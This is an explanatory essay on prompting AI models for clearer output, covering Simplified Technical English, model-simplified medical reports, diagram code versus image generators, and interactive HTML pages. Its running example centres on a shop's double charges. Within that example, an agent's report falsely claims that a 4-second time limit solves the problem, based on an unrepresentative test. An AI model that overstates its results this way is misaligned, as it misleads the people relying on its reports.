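> Explain what you found to the owner of a small online shop. Start with the answer. Always use the same name for the same thing, and explain each technical term when it first appears. Make clear who or what does each action. Put conditions first, and give one instruction per sentence. Aim for sentences under 25 words, but write a longer one if splitting it would hide a connection. Prefer positive statements to negative ones, and write quantities as numerals. Keep every important number, exception and expression of doubt.

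The requests for positive statements and numerals come from a 2026 experiment on instructions for nuclear plants.

### Tests with readers

Airlines adopted the standard before anyone had shown that it worked. Jahchan, Condamines and Cannesson (2016), in *To What Extent Does Text Simplification Entail a More Optimized Comprehension*, cite a critic who asked in 1988 what research the standard was based on. They also review five experiments from 1995 to 1998 that tested it. Participants used aircraft maintenance cards written either in an older version or in what was then called Simplified English. Some experiments tested reading comprehension, and in others participants carried out the maintenance itself.

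Two of the five found better comprehension overall. In both, comprehension improved on the long, difficult cards but did not differ significantly on the easy ones. The other three found no significant advantage. None of them found that people worked significantly faster with the simplified cards, and in one experiment people took longer over the easier cards. One possible reason is that simplified text can be longer, as in the payment report, which doubled in length.

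One of the two successful teams recommended the standard especially for difficult cards and non-native readers. Airlines had requested the language for non-native readers, but the two experiments that tested only those readers found no significant gain, although a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The simplified versions did not harm comprehension. People wrote all the cards, so none of the experiments tested rewriting by a model.

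Jahchan and colleagues, two of whom worked for Airbus, were designing a new language for Airbus cockpit messages. They suspected that simplification can go too far, and they cite a 1976 NASA experiment by Carol Simpson on spoken warnings. Pilots reacted about a second sooner to full sentences such as "The fuel pressure is low" than to two-word messages such as "fuel low", even counting the time the extra words took. The key words were also about 20% more intelligible in sentences. Reading is different from listening, but the result suggests that shorter text isn't always clearer, and that a model that drops every optional word may make its output harder to understand.

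*User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry* (Martel, Arguel and colleagues, 2026) tested rules individually, which is more useful for deciding what to put in a prompt. The study covered ten rules for French instructions and included 89 people, 55 of them nuclear engineers. Each person memorised a three-digit number, read an instruction, judged a statement about it and then recalled the number. Remembering the number kept part of their memory busy, so they had to rely more on the wording and less on what they already knew. Half of the instructions came from nuclear documents, and the other half were about cooking but had the same grammar.

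The table gives the results for seven of the rules. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect.

| Rule | Effect on correct answers | p |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sentences to 25 words | No overall gain | 0.897 |
| Put the condition first | No overall gain | 0.641 |
| Repeat the noun instead of using a pronoun | No overall gain | 0.384 |
| Mark conditions with "if" and "otherwise" | Gain in cooking instructions only | 0.206 overall |
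| Avoid negation | Gain | below 0.001 |
| Write quantities as numerals | Gain | 0.004 |
| Write "X or more" or "X or less" | Gain | below 0.001 |

In the payment example, avoiding negation changes "The server does not reject a request unless its label is already on record" to "The server rejects a request only if its label is already on record." The STE rules described above do not require this change, because both sentences are active and have fewer than 25 words. The sample prompt therefore includes a separate instruction to use positive statements.

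The results for the other rules are less reliable than they look in the table. The researchers started from only 20 nuclear instructions for ten rules, plus the matching cooking instructions. Only 48 people completed the half of the experiment that covered numerals and "X or more". People also saw each sentence alone, so a pronoun had few other nouns it could refer to. The 25-word limit may still help in a long report, where readers gradually tire, but that is little reason to make it the main demand in a prompt.

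The engineers also did better than the others on the cooking instructions, where their knowledge of nuclear plants couldn't help. Martel and colleagues think the engineers were used to difficult sentences from years of reading technical documents. For the same reason, the shop's programmer may misjudge whether the owner will understand the agent's report.

### Medical reports rewritten by models

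The best evidence on text that a model has simplified comes from hospitals. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, had ChatGPT rewrite five German documents, including two scan reports, a surgical report and a discharge summary. They told it to aim for a reading level of about 11 to 12 years and keep all the clinical information. They generated ten versions of each document, checked them against a list of the original's contents and found nothing missing. They then chose one version of each for the test.

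They then randomly assigned 576 people without medical training to read either an original or a simplified document, and 439 completed the comprehension questions. Readers of the simplified MRI report got 80.3% of the answers right, compared with 53.7% for readers of the original. Comprehension was also significantly better for the simplified versions of the other four documents. This randomized comparison is much stronger evidence for Karpathy's general idea than his own liking for plain text.

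However, the prompt asked for language suitable for laypeople, while STE would let a surgeon keep every surgical term. The result supports asking for plainer text, but the improvement may have come from the everyday words and not from shorter sentences or stricter grammar.

*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* (Horr, Walther and colleagues, 2026) describes a second German trial, in which 100 people in a radiology waiting area rated a report on an invented brain scan. Half read a conventional report and half read a version simplified by GPT-4o, without knowing that AI was involved. The average rating for overall impression was 4.21 out of 5 for the simplified report and 2.05 for the conventional one. The researchers did not test comprehension, and patients can like a report but still misunderstand what it says about a tumour.

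In both trials, someone compared the simplified text with the original before any participant saw it. Two experienced radiologists did this in the brain scan trial. The shop's owner has no such safeguard when a model simplifies a report on demand. Neither trial tested originals that contained mistakes. If the original is wrong, better comprehension would mean that more people understand the mistake and perhaps believe it.

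*Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* (Krenn, Loder and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 studies of models rewriting leaflets and similar texts for patients. All 31 used readability formulas, and none tested whether laypeople understood the results. The rewriting often made the texts less accurate. The review covers research up to May 2025, so current models may make fewer errors, but that wouldn't make the formulas a better measure of understanding.

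A widely used formula, Flesch Reading Ease, gives higher scores to easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

The sentences "The label stops all double charges" and "The limit stops all double charges" each have six words and nine syllables, so each scores 206.835 − 1.015 × 6 − 84.6 × 1.5 = 73.8. In the payment example, the first is true and the second is false. A model could replace the right fix with the wrong one without changing the score.

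### Lost doubts and exceptions

Simplification can also make a true statement false. Suppose the agent had written, "A 4-second limit should stop most of the double charges." This is correct, because the number would fall from 300 a day to 100. But "should" is not an approved word, according to skills.sh's *STE*, an add-on in a directory of tools for agents. A careless rewrite could drop both "should" and "most of", leaving the false statement "A 4-second limit stops the double charges."

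A careful writer can avoid this mistake in STE by writing, "With a time limit of 4 seconds, the number of double charges decreases from 300 to 100 each day." This sentence has 19 words, which is within STE's word limit, and it is more informative than the original. But to write it, the model needs the figures and has to notice that "most" matters.

Jahchan and colleagues give an example from the Plain English Campaign, which promotes clear writing in general. A long sentence about "high-quality learning environments" and "the on-going learning process" became "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." The new sentence leaves out tutoring, home-schooling and universities, though most readers would prefer it. It also places learning in childhood, while the original described a continuing process. These changes hardly matter on a poster, but in a contract or a set of research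 findings, similar changes could alter who is entitled to something or what researchers appear to have discovered.

ASD responds to this worry by saying that STE does not change the meaning of a technical text if the writer uses it correctly. It points out that the standard requires writers with a high level of technical and linguistic expertise. This is reassuring when a specialist is writing a manual, but much less so when someone asks for STE because they couldn't understand the original, since they can't tell if something is missing.

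### Whether models follow the rules

Karpathy reported that models know the standard well. ASD, which maintains the standard, states in *Tools for STE* that no language checking tool, including AI-based tools, can write STE or convert other text into it. It also says that the accuracy of AI-based tools' suggestions varies.

The two positions can be reconciled. A current model can turn a dense paragraph into short, active sentences, so ASD's statement is too strong if it means that software can't produce a useful draft. It is much more convincing as a statement about compliance, because ASD wants a trained writer to take responsibility for the meaning of every word, and a model's draft doesn't come with one. Some of the maintainers give certified training, so they have a modest stake in human expertise, but their caution about aircraft manuals is still sensible.

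A model is most likely to imitate the style without obeying the rules when it has to follow the dictionary. It must reproduce about 900 approved words with their permitted meanings, and many words that look simple are not approved. The instructions in skills.sh's *STE* warn that compliance "CANNOT come from memory" and give "qualified", "ensure" and "should" as words that a writer would wrongly expect to be approved. The add-on therefore runs a checking program and claims compliance only for text that passes.

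*Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation* describes older text generators whose makers could build Simplified Technical English (STE) into the grammar and vocabulary, so that all of the output would comply. Instructing a language model to use STE makes approved words more likely, but the model can still produce other words.

A checking program helps with only some of the rules. According to ASD, a good one should catch long sentences, long noun groups and the passive voice. It can't determine whether a paragraph opens with its main point or whether the text makes sense. A program that only compares words with a list would also accept "Follow the safety instructions", because "follow" is an approved word, though not with this meaning.

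There seems to be no published test of how often current models break the rules when someone asks for STE. The closest evidence is the review by Krenn and colleagues, in which older models often missed the reading level researchers requested, especially when it was low, but that target is different from STE. A proper test would give several models the same agent reports and try three kinds of prompt: one that only names the standard, one that lists the rules, and one that adds the dictionary and a checker. Trained STE writers could then count the violations and look for changes in meaning.

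A company whose contract requires STE needs strict compliance. The shop's owner can do without it, because a report that breaks a dozen dictionary rules may still be clear. A reader can quickly check how closely a model is following the standard by searching its answer for "should", "ensure" and verbs ending in "-ing". If they appear, the model has followed the standard only partly, which may be what the reader wants.

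### The habit before Karpathy's post

People were giving models this instruction at least two months before Karpathy recommended it. AminBlg's *SimpleEnglish*, an add-on that makes agents write documentation in STE, was public by the end of July 2026. The Hermes agent later offered a version of it as an optional extra. *ASD STE100 Simplified Technical English*, a set of notes from that August, explains that the instruction is attractive because models tend to write long, hedged prose but follow strict rulebooks well.

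skills.sh's *Writing simplified technical English* adds a reason that fits agents particularly well. Their output is often correct and still unreadable, and switching between synonyms can make one action look like three. Other developers want STE for text that no person will read. skills.sh's *Simplified Technical English (ASD-STE100)* is meant for error messages and for instructions that one agent passes to another, where nobody is available to clear up an ambiguity.

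The fashion annoyed some people, including Mehta, who in August called the whole practice of humanising model output "dumb". A narrower complaint in the August notes is that the introduction to AminBlg's add-on has the familiar marks of machine writing. This reflects more on the introduction than on the rules, but it suggests that someone can know the standard well enough to build a tool around it and still publish text that readers recognise as a model's.

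The developer woosal1337 points out in *asd-ste100* that a text can pass every automatic check and still fail its reader because the answer is in the fourth paragraph. The add-on therefore has a second set of rules for the order of a reply, written for a reader with ADHD. The rewritten payment report has the same problem, because the owner has to read eight sentences before finding out what to do. Moving the instructions to the top would fix that, but the remedy they give would still be wrong.

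## Asking for a diagram or an image

Even in plain English, the report on the double charges describes one event at a time. To see why the customer pays twice, the shop's owner has to remember the first charge while reading about the time limit and the second request. A diagram can show one charge below the other, so the owner sees both at once.

Karpathy put diagrams and images in the same step of his list, but models make them in very different ways, and one way gives the reader much more to check.

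### Diagram code and image generators

A model can write code that an ordinary program turns into a picture. With programs such as Mermaid and Graphviz, the model lists the boxes and the arrows between them, and the program arranges them. In SVG, a picture format that web browsers display, the model has to position every line and word itself, which gives it more control over the layout but also more chances to make mistakes.

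The alternative is an image generator, which produces the picture directly as a grid of coloured dots. It draws letters the same way it draws leaves, so it can misspell a word that was correct in the prompt. *CAGE* (2026) includes a diagram of photosynthesis in which a commercial generator labelled a leaf's pores "Stomaata" instead of "stomata". When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote code for the study's 400 prompts, 96% of the labels were exactly right, but the diagrams looked dull and scored 2.1 out of 5 for appearance.

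Code is also easier to correct. If an arrow points at the wrong box, the owner can fix it by changing one name in the code. An image generator has to repaint at least part of the picture and may spoil something that was right. According to *TypedInk* (2026), image generators make better-looking academic diagrams than code does, but their diagrams are harder to edit and less accurate with numbers.

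Finally, a reader can inspect a diagram's code, just as they can a chart's. In Mermaid, for example, each arrow has its own line of code.

*Text to Automata Diagrams* (Young, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using students' hand-drawn automata, which are diagrams of a machine's possible states with arrows for the moves between them. GPT-4o described each drawing in words, and a person corrected a copy of the description. The researchers then generated pictures from both versions, either directly or through code in TikZ, a drawing language for scientific documents. Two people rated how well 20 diagrams of each kind matched the originals, from 1 (a different machine) to 5 (a full match).

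| Description | Average score, drawn from code | Average score, direct image |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 2.95 | 2.85 |
| Corrected by a person | 4.65 | 3.6 |

Code did much better, but only after a person had corrected the description. Without that correction, both methods produced missing or extra arrows and misplaced labels. The sample is small and GPT-4o is old, but newer models will face the same problem, because no drawing method can make up for a wrong description.

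Code can fail to produce a diagram or produce a wrong one. In a larger test, *Math-Vision Diagrams* (Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,920 descriptions of competition mathematics diagrams to nine models that write code and two image generators. The image generators produced a picture at least 99.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code ran only 70.7% of the time, although its outlines matched the originals best when it did. GPT-5.4 often miscalculated positions in code that ran without errors, so the picture was wrong. This is worse than a failure to run, because a reader will notice a missing picture but may not notice a misplaced point.

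Mermaid is the sensible choice for the payment example because the labels have to be exact, and with Mermaid the model doesn't have to calculate any positions. An image generator makes more sense when the reader wants to know what something looks like.

### Why a diagram can save effort

Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987) gives the classic explanation of why diagrams help. It compares texts and diagrams that contain the same information, meaning a reader could work out everything in one from the other. Even so, a reader may be able to draw a conclusion much faster from one of them. A text presents its facts in a single sequence, while a diagram arranges them by location, so it can place related facts near each other.

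One of their examples is a physics problem with three pulleys, several ropes and two weights. The first weight is 1, and the solver has to find the second weight that keeps everything in balance. The solution takes seven steps and gives an answer of 5. In one step, a pulley has a tension of 1 on each side, so the rope holding it up carries 2.

Each step is easy but needs facts from different sentences. Larkin and Simon described a simple procedure that searches the statements in order, and counted 138 item checks before it reached the answer. With a diagram, the solver moves from a rope to the pulley it touches and finds the next fact there, with almost no searching.

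Those counts come from a theoretical problem solver, not from timing real readers, and a skilled reader may search a text more cleverly than the procedure did. Still, the mechanism fits the payment example well. The two charges are several sentences apart in the written report, while in a suitable diagram they are two arrows that end at the same card.

The diagram has to be suitable, though, and Larkin and Simon warn that nothing ensures that a particular diagram groups the facts the reader needs. A model could draw the shop's website, database, payment server and bank, connect them all correctly, and still not show the owner why some customers pay twice.

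Charts have a similar limitation. In *The Science of Visual Data Communication*, Franconeri, Padilla and colleagues (2021) review research showing that people see broad patterns in displays of data quickly but are slow to compare one subset of the values with another. Suppose the shop plots its double charges for every hour of a month, with one line for each time limit. The owner will see immediately that the line for 4 seconds is lower, but will need much more time to see whether the longer limit helps more at weekends. A chart meant to answer that question should plot the weekday and weekend reductions side by side.

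### Putting words beside the parts they explain

There is much more experimental evidence on how to lay out a picture than on whether to ask a model for one. *Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 reviews of teaching materials that use words and pictures together, covering 1,189 studies and 78,177 participants. It reports results as *g*, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

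Placing related words and pictures close together improved learning by *g* = 0.63. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner with nearby labels did better than about 74% of learners whose labels were farther away. Arrows, highlighting and other cues to the important parts had a smaller effect (*g* = 0.43). Removing interesting but irrelevant details also helped (*g* = 0.33).

These effects may be smaller for the shop's owner, who can look at a diagram for as long as necessary. Good design mattered less when people could go at their own pace (0.27) than in lectures and other settings where they couldn't (0.41). It mattered more for complicated material (0.70) than for simple material (0.20), though this comparison rests on only four pooled results. Only one of the 29 reviews formally assessed the quality of its studies. These results compare one design with another, so they support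 moving a label closer to its box but can't show that the diagram works better than a paragraph.

Zinner revised the opening diagram of a web page about how GPT models work, which showed what happens when someone sends a message to a chatbot. The names "Chat app" and "Model service" stood above two rows of boxes that contained only the actions, so readers had to match names with boxes to see which part wrote the reply. Zinner had an agent put the name inside each box, beside its action. He had overlooked the problem because he already knew which part did what. A model drawing a process it has just investigated may overlook it for the same reason, and may need a reminder to label each box.

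His other repair was to a table that was easy to read but misleading. The page used the question of who wrote *Wuthering Heights* to show how a model chooses its next piece of text. An early table gave "Emily" a probability of 92%, "Charlotte" 4% and "Anne" 2%. Because all three Brontë sisters wrote novels, these looked like the model's estimates of which sister was the author. They were actually the probabilities of different ways to begin the reply. A reply that begins "The novel" can also name Emily Brontë.

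A note beside the table explained the difference, but the picture still gave the opposite impression. An AI reviewer spotted the problem, and choosing better examples fixed it. The new table lists "Emily" at 55%, "The" at 25% and "Wuthering" at 12%. The percentages in both tables are invented for illustration, as the page states, and anyone who asks a model for a chart should check whether its numbers are invented too.

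### Drawing the repeated charge

Before asking for a picture, it helps to write down the one question it has to answer. "Explain the double charges" is too broad, because it could mean how they happen, how often, or which systems they involve, and each needs a different type of picture.

| Type | What it shows | Question in the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence diagram | Messages between parts, in order | Why does one payment lead to two charges? |
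| Flowchart | Choices and their results | What does the program do if no answer arrives? |
| Structure diagram | Parts and their connections | Which systems handle a payment? |
| Chart | Amounts | How many double charges does each fix leave? |

The next step is to limit the elements. Three parts are enough to explain the repeated charge: the shop's program, the payment server and the customer's card. The shop's database and its confirmation emails may be important to the business, but they would only get in the way here. A good prompt would be:

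> Draw a sequence diagram in Mermaid that explains why one payment can charge the customer's card twice. Show only the shop's program, the payment server and the customer's card. Label every arrow in plain words, and use the same names as in your report. Below the diagram, give the evidence for each arrow and mark any arrow you have assumed.

The model might return this code, in which `->>` draws a solid arrow for a message and `-->>` draws a dashed one for a reply:

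```
sequenceDiagram
    participant P as Shop's program
    participant S as Payment server
    participant C as Customer's card
    P->>S: payment request
    S->>C: first charge
    Note over P: no answer within 2 s
    P->>S: request again
    S->>C: second charge
    S-->>P: first answer
    S-->>P: second answer
```

Mermaid would turn it into a picture arranged roughly like this, with time running from top to bottom:

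```
Shop's program         Payment server        Customer's card
      |                      |                      |
      |-- payment request -->|                      |
      |                      |---- first charge --->|
      | no answer within 2 s |                      |
      |-- request again ---->|                      |
      |                      |---- second charge -->|
      |<-- first answer -----|                      |
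      |<-- second answer ----|                      |
```

The owner can now see the fault. The first charge has already reached the card when the program gives up waiting.

The last step is to check every arrow against the source, which here is the plain version of the agent's report.

| Arrow | Support in the report |
|---|---|
| Payment request | It mentions "the first request" |
| First charge | "the server charged the card after the first request" |
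| Request again | "the program sends the request again" |
| Second charge | "the customer pays two times" |
| First answer | "If an answer is late" |
| Second answer | None |

The second answer is a reasonable assumption, since the server normally replies to every request, but the agent never reported one. The order of the last few arrows is also an assumption, because an answer that takes 2.1 seconds might well arrive before the second charge. A sentence can leave the order open, but a sequence diagram has to put each arrow somewhere, and the reader can't tell which positions are known and which are assumed.

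The diagram shows how a double charge happens but not how often. It would look the same if the shop had 3 double charges a day instead of 300. Changing "2 s" to "4 s" would leave every arrow in place. This is useful because it shows that a longer limit can't rule out the fault, but it wouldn't show that the longer limit reduces double charges to 100 a day.

An accurate diagram could still support the agent's false claim that a 4-second limit solves the problem. If it showed the agent's test, in which the answer takes 3 seconds, the owner would see one request, one answer and one charge, and would probably conclude that the fix works. So it helps to ask for a second diagram of a case in which the fix fails.

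To compare the fixes, the owner needs a bar chart showing 300 double charges for the current set-up, 100 for the 4-second limit and 0 for the unique label. Leaving out the bar for the unique label would repeat the mistake in the Brontë table, because the other two bars, though correct, would make the 4-second limit look like the best fix. The model should also print the number 0, since a bar with no height is easy to miss. If the owner wants to try other time limits, an interactive web page would be better than a fixed chart.

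### Booch's reply and UML

Grady Booch replied to Karpathy's post by pointing to the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software diagrams that he helped create. UML defines several kinds of diagram, including the sequence diagram, and gives fixed meanings to their boxes, lines and arrowheads. This does for diagrams some of what Simplified Technical English does for words, because an engineer who knows UML doesn't have to guess what a dashed arrow means.

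The shop's owner may not know the notation. Larkin and Simon argue that a diagram helps only people who have learned to draw conclusions from it, and they suggest this is why some physics students see no value in drawing one. Booch's suggestion therefore suits the shop's programmer better than the owner, who needs either a short key or a diagram with very few symbols. The sequence diagram above is simple enough for both.

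A model may also get the notation wrong. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a review of research on UML and database diagrams, lists invented elements, wrong relationships, omissions and broken notation rules, particularly in complex tasks. These findings concern accuracy, but a reader could still misunderstand an accurate UML diagram. By Larkin and Simon's reasoning, readers who have never learned UML are the most likely to do so.

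### What models get wrong

The test closest to the payment diagram is *MermaidSeqBench* (Shbita, Ahmed and DeLuca, 2025). Older open models wrote Mermaid code for 132 sequence diagrams, and two other AI models scored the results on six criteria, including syntax, logic and completeness. The largest model tested, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 87% to 89% for syntax but only 71% to 72% for showing errors and changes of status. That weakness matters here because the double charge begins when an answer fails to arrive in time. The tests also included no loops, so they don't cover a program that keeps resending a request. The two judges differed by as much as 24 percentage points on other scores, so the pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

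Code that won't run is a common problem, but usually a minor one. *OmniDiagram* (2026) found that syntax errors in Mermaid and PlantUML, a similar program, hardly decreased as models got larger. A reader can paste the code into Mermaid's online editor and give the model any error message, which is easier than repairing missing facts.

In *DiagramEval*, Liang and You (2025) asked three models to draw the diagrams of 361 computer vision papers as SVG, then used another model to help extract the labels and connections and compare them with the originals. Half or more were missing or unrecognisable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the most labels, about 51% of those in the originals, but its diagrams had 32 labelled elements on average, compared with 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 for Llama 4 Maverick, and fewer than a third of its labels matched anything in the original. Some of the unmatched labels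 may have been correct facts that the human artist had left out, but they would still clutter the picture, so it helps to name the permitted elements in the prompt.

Image generators add errors of their own. *Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) lists garbled labels, invented parts, arrows that point the wrong way and decorative pictures that contain no diagram. In one drawing of signals inside a cell, a generator labeled the protein mTOR "MOTOR". Chen's small trial compared only three systems, so its rankings mean little, but the list is useful for knowing what to check. A reversed arrow is the most dangerous of these errors because the picture can still look professional. In the payment example, it could make the server appear to start the second request.

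More recent models do better, though people still tend to prefer human work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SciDiagBench*, used GPT-5.4 to plan scientific diagrams from papers and Gemini 3 Pro Image to draw them. Three doctoral students compared the results with the published originals. They broadly agreed on 105 pairs, preferring the original in 70 and the generated diagram in 35, usually by a small margin. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already be narrower. The students judged quality and did not take a comprehension test.

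Wang and colleagues scored layout separately from logic because an AI judge, like a person, can overrate a tidy diagram with wrong connections. The researchers also left plots and tables out of the test, reasoning that exact tools suit them better than image generators do.

The choice of source can prevent some errors before the drawing starts. Most systems for scientific figures work from a written description, but *Code2Figure* (2026) draws an editable diagram from the program code itself, because agents now revise code so often that the code is the most current record of a method. The same approach makes sense for the shop. An agent that draws the repeated charge from the program's code and the payment server's records, rather than only from its own report, can check whether a second answer arrived instead of guessing.

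## Asking for an interactive web page

A chart of the three set-ups in the payment example covers only the cases its maker expected. If the owner wants to know what will happen in December, when the shop might take twice as many payments, someone has to draw a new chart. A web page can recalculate the result as soon as the owner changes a number.

### What the model writes

When a prompt ends with "in HTML", the model returns a file of code. Strictly speaking, HTML only describes the structure of a page, such as its headings, paragraphs and buttons. The model usually adds CSS, a language for colours, sizes and positions, and JavaScript, a programming language that lets the page respond to the reader. All three fit in one file, which an ordinary browser can open. A very small page for the payment example looks like this:

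```
<style> strong { font-size: 2em } </style>

<label>Time limit in seconds
  <input id="limit" type="range" min="2" max="4" step="2" value="2">
</label>
<p><strong id="result">300</strong> double charges a day</p>

<script>
  const payments = 10000;
  const lateShare = { 2: 0.03, 4: 0.01 };
  limit.oninput = () => {
    result.textContent = payments * lateShare[limit.value];
  };
</script>
```

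The first line enlarges the result, the `<input>` line creates a slider, and the script multiplies the number of payments by the share of late answers. Moving the slider from 2 to 4 changes the result from 300 to 100. The slider has two positions because the owner has figures for only two limits.

The browser runs the script on the user's computer, and the model isn't involved when the slider moves. In a chat, a model might get one setting right and the next one wrong. The page applies the same formula every time, but a mistake in that formula can make every result wrong.

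Pike lists several things that HTML offers and plain text doesn't, including filters, sections that expand, and objects the reader can drag. Expanding sections would let the owner click on the 300 double charges and see when each one happened, without first scrolling past them all. A slider lets the owner test a guess. The page shows that doubling the time limit reduces the double charges from 300 to 100, while many people would expect 150. It helps to write the guess down before moving the slider, because it is easy to see the result and feel that one knew it all along.

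### Building the payment page

As with a diagram, the owner should start with a question, in this case "How does the time limit affect the number of customers who pay twice?" The owner should then choose which quantities the reader can change. The time limit is an obvious one, and the number of payments is useful because it varies with the season. A checkbox for the unique label lets the owner compare both fixes.

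The page should also count repeats and double charges separately. If it showed only double charges, a 60-second limit would seem to have no drawback, even though a customer whose request was lost would wait a full minute before the program tried again.

The data and the formula should be visible on the page, so that the owner can check both. A suitable prompt would be:

> Make a single HTML file that shows the owner of a small online shop how the time limit affects the number of customers who pay twice. Calculate the results from the answer times in the payment server's records, not from the conclusion of your report. Let me change the time limit, the number of payments a day and whether each payment has a unique label. Give me a slider and a box for exact numbers. Show repeats and double charges separately, with the formula and the source of the data below them. Where you have no data, write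 "no data" instead of estimating. Don't include customer details. The page must not load anything from the internet or send anything to it.

The last step is to try settings for which the owner already knows the answer.

| Setting | Correct double charges per day | What a different number suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, no label | 300 | The data or the formula is wrong |
| 4 seconds, no label | 100 | If it is 0, the page has copied the report's error |
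| 2 seconds, unique label | 0, with 300 repeats | The page confuses repeats with charges |
| 2 seconds, no label, 20,000 payments | 600 | The model typed in the result instead of calculating it |
| 0 seconds, no label | 10,000 | The page is estimating the late answers |

The 4-second test is the most important. A model that relies on the sentence "A time limit of 4 seconds stops the double charges" could write a script that shows 300 double charges for any limit below 4 seconds and 0 for any limit of 4 seconds or more. The owner would move the slider, see the double charges disappear and feel that they had tested the claim themselves, when they had only read the agent's sentence again in another form.

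Passing the tests at 2 and 4 seconds isn't enough, because a smooth slider also needs figures for 3 or 5 seconds. A model without them may draw a line through the two points it has. The table compares a straight line, which removes 100 double charges for each extra second, with a curve that removes two thirds of the remaining double charges for every 2 extra seconds.

| Time limit | Straight line | Curve |
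|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 500 | 900 |
| 2 seconds | 300 | 300 |
| 3 seconds | 200 | 173 |
| 4 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| 5 seconds | 0 | 58 |
| 6 seconds | −100 | 33 |

Both are correct at 2 and 4 seconds. But the straight line repeats the agent's mistake one second later, since the double charges seem to end at a 5-second limit. The negative number at 6 seconds would reveal this mistake, unless the model had written the page to replace negative numbers with 0. Both are also badly wrong at 0 seconds, where every answer is late and all 10,000 customers pay twice.

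The curve looks more believable, but nobody measured it either. The reliable method is to count how many answers in the server's records took longer than the chosen limit. If the model can't get those records, a slider with two positions is better than a smooth one with invented values.

### Choosing the level of detail

The AI researcher Elie Bakouch considers interactive pages among the quickest ways to understand a model's output. He adds that models tend to choose the wrong level of abstraction and that a good page takes many rounds of correction.

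In the payment example, a page that is too detailed might let the owner inspect every message between the program and the server, including technical headers, but never total the double charges. A page that is too abstract might have a slider from "fast" to "reliable" but give no figures for seconds or customers. Both could be free of errors and still be useless to someone choosing between two fixes. The prompt above names the reader, the question and the controls to help prevent this.

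Experimental evidence supports working in rounds. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first writes a specification of the page, including what each button should do. It then generates several versions, has a model score them, and improves the best one, for up to five rounds. People compared its pages with ones that the same model, Claude 3.7, made when asked only to help "with UI". They preferred the system's pages in 75% of comparisons and the other pages in 17%.

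Better models may need less help. Google's researchers compared detailed instructions with a minimal prompt, and the detailed version scored 57 points higher on the Elo rating scale, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the time. Neither experiment measured whether the pages were at the right level for a particular reader, which is the problem Bakouch describes.

### How people rate generated pages

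Google brought generated pages to its Gemini app and its search engine in November 2025. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. The model receives the user's question and long instructions, which were about 3,000 words in an early version. It can search the web and generate images, and it then writes a complete page. Small programs repair common faults before the browser displays the page. When asked to explain fractals, for example, the model made a page with sliders for building a Koch snowflake step by step.

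The researchers took 92 prompts that people had typed into LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, and asked raters to choose between pairs of answers. They paid freelance web developers $100 to $130 for each human-made page. Each page took about three to five hours, and the developers could use AI tools.

| Generated page compared with | Raters preferred the generated page | Raters preferred the alternative |
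|---|---|---|
| Page made by a hired developer | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Text with Markdown formatting | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Top Google search result | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% |

Google says the generated pages are at least comparable with the developers' in half of cases, including the 14.7% of comparisons in which raters had no preference. On a separate set of prompts chosen by the researchers, raters preferred the developers' pages by a wider margin, 55.5% to 30.0%. Still, the generated pages take a minute or two to make and did surprisingly well against pages that took several hours of paid work.

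Raters saw finished pages, so their ratings didn't account for the wait. They were judging answers to other people's questions, and the researchers recorded only which answer they preferred. One prompt in the separate set was "is 897 prime?" It isn't, because 897 = 3 × 299. A preference for a colourful page about prime numbers doesn't show whether the page got this right or whether the rater could now work out if 899 is prime. In the announcement of the system, also called *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) acknowledged "occasional inaccuracies" in the pages.

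Chen and colleagues found a similar preference, but its size depended heavily on the comparison. Their pages beat text answers from Claude 3.7 by 84% to 12% and text answers from GPT-4o by 69% to 30%. The researchers had removed the interactive parts from about a quarter of Claude's answers to get pure text, which may have left some of them incomplete. Against GPT-4o, the pages won by 80% to 13% on appearance but by only 54% to 38% on the clarity of the information, which is closer to what Karpathy's readers need.

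Raters' preferences also varied by subject. They preferred the generated page for 93.8% of the prompts about data analysis, but for only 50% of those about advanced AI and machine learning. The researchers think step-by-step text still works well for the mathematics in that subject. The payment example is mostly a question about data, so it should suit a page.

When 76 people brought 380 of their own typical questions, the generated pages won 50.8% of the comparisons and lost 41.1%. This lead is far smaller than the one on the prepared prompts, but the questions also differed and included personal and emotional matters. About 30% of the people strongly preferred pages, 18% strongly preferred chat, and for the other half it depended on the question. Even someone who likes generated pages may be better off with text for some questions.

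Having a second model judge the page doesn't solve the problem. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which AI judges matched people's opinions of interfaces only moderately well. In *PerceptUI* (2026), agreement was low for every AI judge that compared generated web pages from screenshots. The researchers suggest that some preferences depend on how a page behaves, which a screenshot can't show. In the payment example, a correct page and one that drops to 0 at 4 seconds would look identical in a screenshot taken at 2 seconds. An agent that checks the page should open it in a browser and move the slider.

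### Whether interaction improves understanding

People can prefer an explanation without understanding more from it. *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025) compared three versions of a dashboard that showed students their progress in a course. Students rated the dashboard's performance much higher with explanations written by a model than with a teacher's (a difference of 0.96 standard deviations), but there was little or no difference when they were asked whether they understood what the system was meant to do. The study doesn't show how well they understood the course, but it is a good reason not to substitute one rating for the other.

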